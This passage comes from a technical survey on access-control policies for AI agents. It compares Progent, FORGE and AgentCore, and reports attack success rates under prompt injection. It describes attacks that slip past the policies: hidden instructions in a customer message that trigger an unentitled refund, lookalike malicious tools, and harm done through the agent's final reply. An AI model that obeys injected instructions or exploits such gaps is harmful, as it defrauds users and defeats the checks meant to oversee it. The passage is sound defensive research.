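### Writing the policies

A correct engine can still enforce the wrong policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent on this point, arguing that writing policies by hand is error-prone and that automatic updates depend on the language model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver limits the second problem because a deceived model can propose new permissions but cannot grant them without approval, although this offers no protection if the user approves everything.

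Shi and colleagues tested generated policies under attack but did not compare them with correct policies. The attack success rate stayed below 5% with every language model they used to write the policies. On ASB, most failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones. Rules written by people with knowledge of the trusted tools reduced the attack success rate to zero.

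Palumbo and colleagues can translate plain-language policies into Datalog with a language model, but they give no guarantee that the result is correct. They recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and every rule has a basis in the requirements. Their own τ²-Bench policies do not enforce the requirement, found in both the airline and retail instructions, that the agent make only one tool call at a time. With FORGE running, the agents still made several calls at once in 34.0% of airline turns that used tools and 20.4% of retail ones.

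AgentCore can also translate plain English into Cedar policies. AWS says the service checks the result against the tools' definitions and uses automated reasoning to find policies that are too permissive or too restrictive. These checks can detect a rule that allows every refund, but they cannot determine whether the limit should have been 100 or 200 unless someone states the intended limit separately.

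### Harmful calls that the policy allows

A more basic limitation of access control is that permission does not depend on purpose. Suppose a customer's message contains hidden instructions to refund 90 euros on a euro order. The refund satisfies R2 whether or not the customer is entitled to it. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that use only the permissions a task requires, giving the example of a seller who manipulates an agent into choosing the seller's product from several valid options.

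Some policies approximate purpose by using more information about the task. Progent allows only the calls that the user's request seems to need. FORGE's provenance policy checks whether the user asked for the action and where its arguments came from. This would stop the 90-euro refund if Dana had only asked the assistant to summarise messages. It would not help if she had asked it to issue whatever refunds customers were owed, because deciding who is owed money is then part of the task. A limit on the total value of refunds could reduce the damage without determining which refunds are justified.

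An agent can also cause harm through what it writes. In Palumbo and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, FORGE blocked harmful calls but did not check the agent's final reply, and the attacks that still succeeded worked through that reply. In a separate case study, they checked text that one agent sent to another. A manager's agent asked when an employee was free, and the employee's agent drafted a reply that mentioned medical appointments. A Datalog rule called a language model to look for such details and blocked the draft. The next version gave only the times. The policy can therefore cover the meaning of a message, but the decision again depends on a language model, and Palumbo and colleagues do not know how often it would fail under attack.
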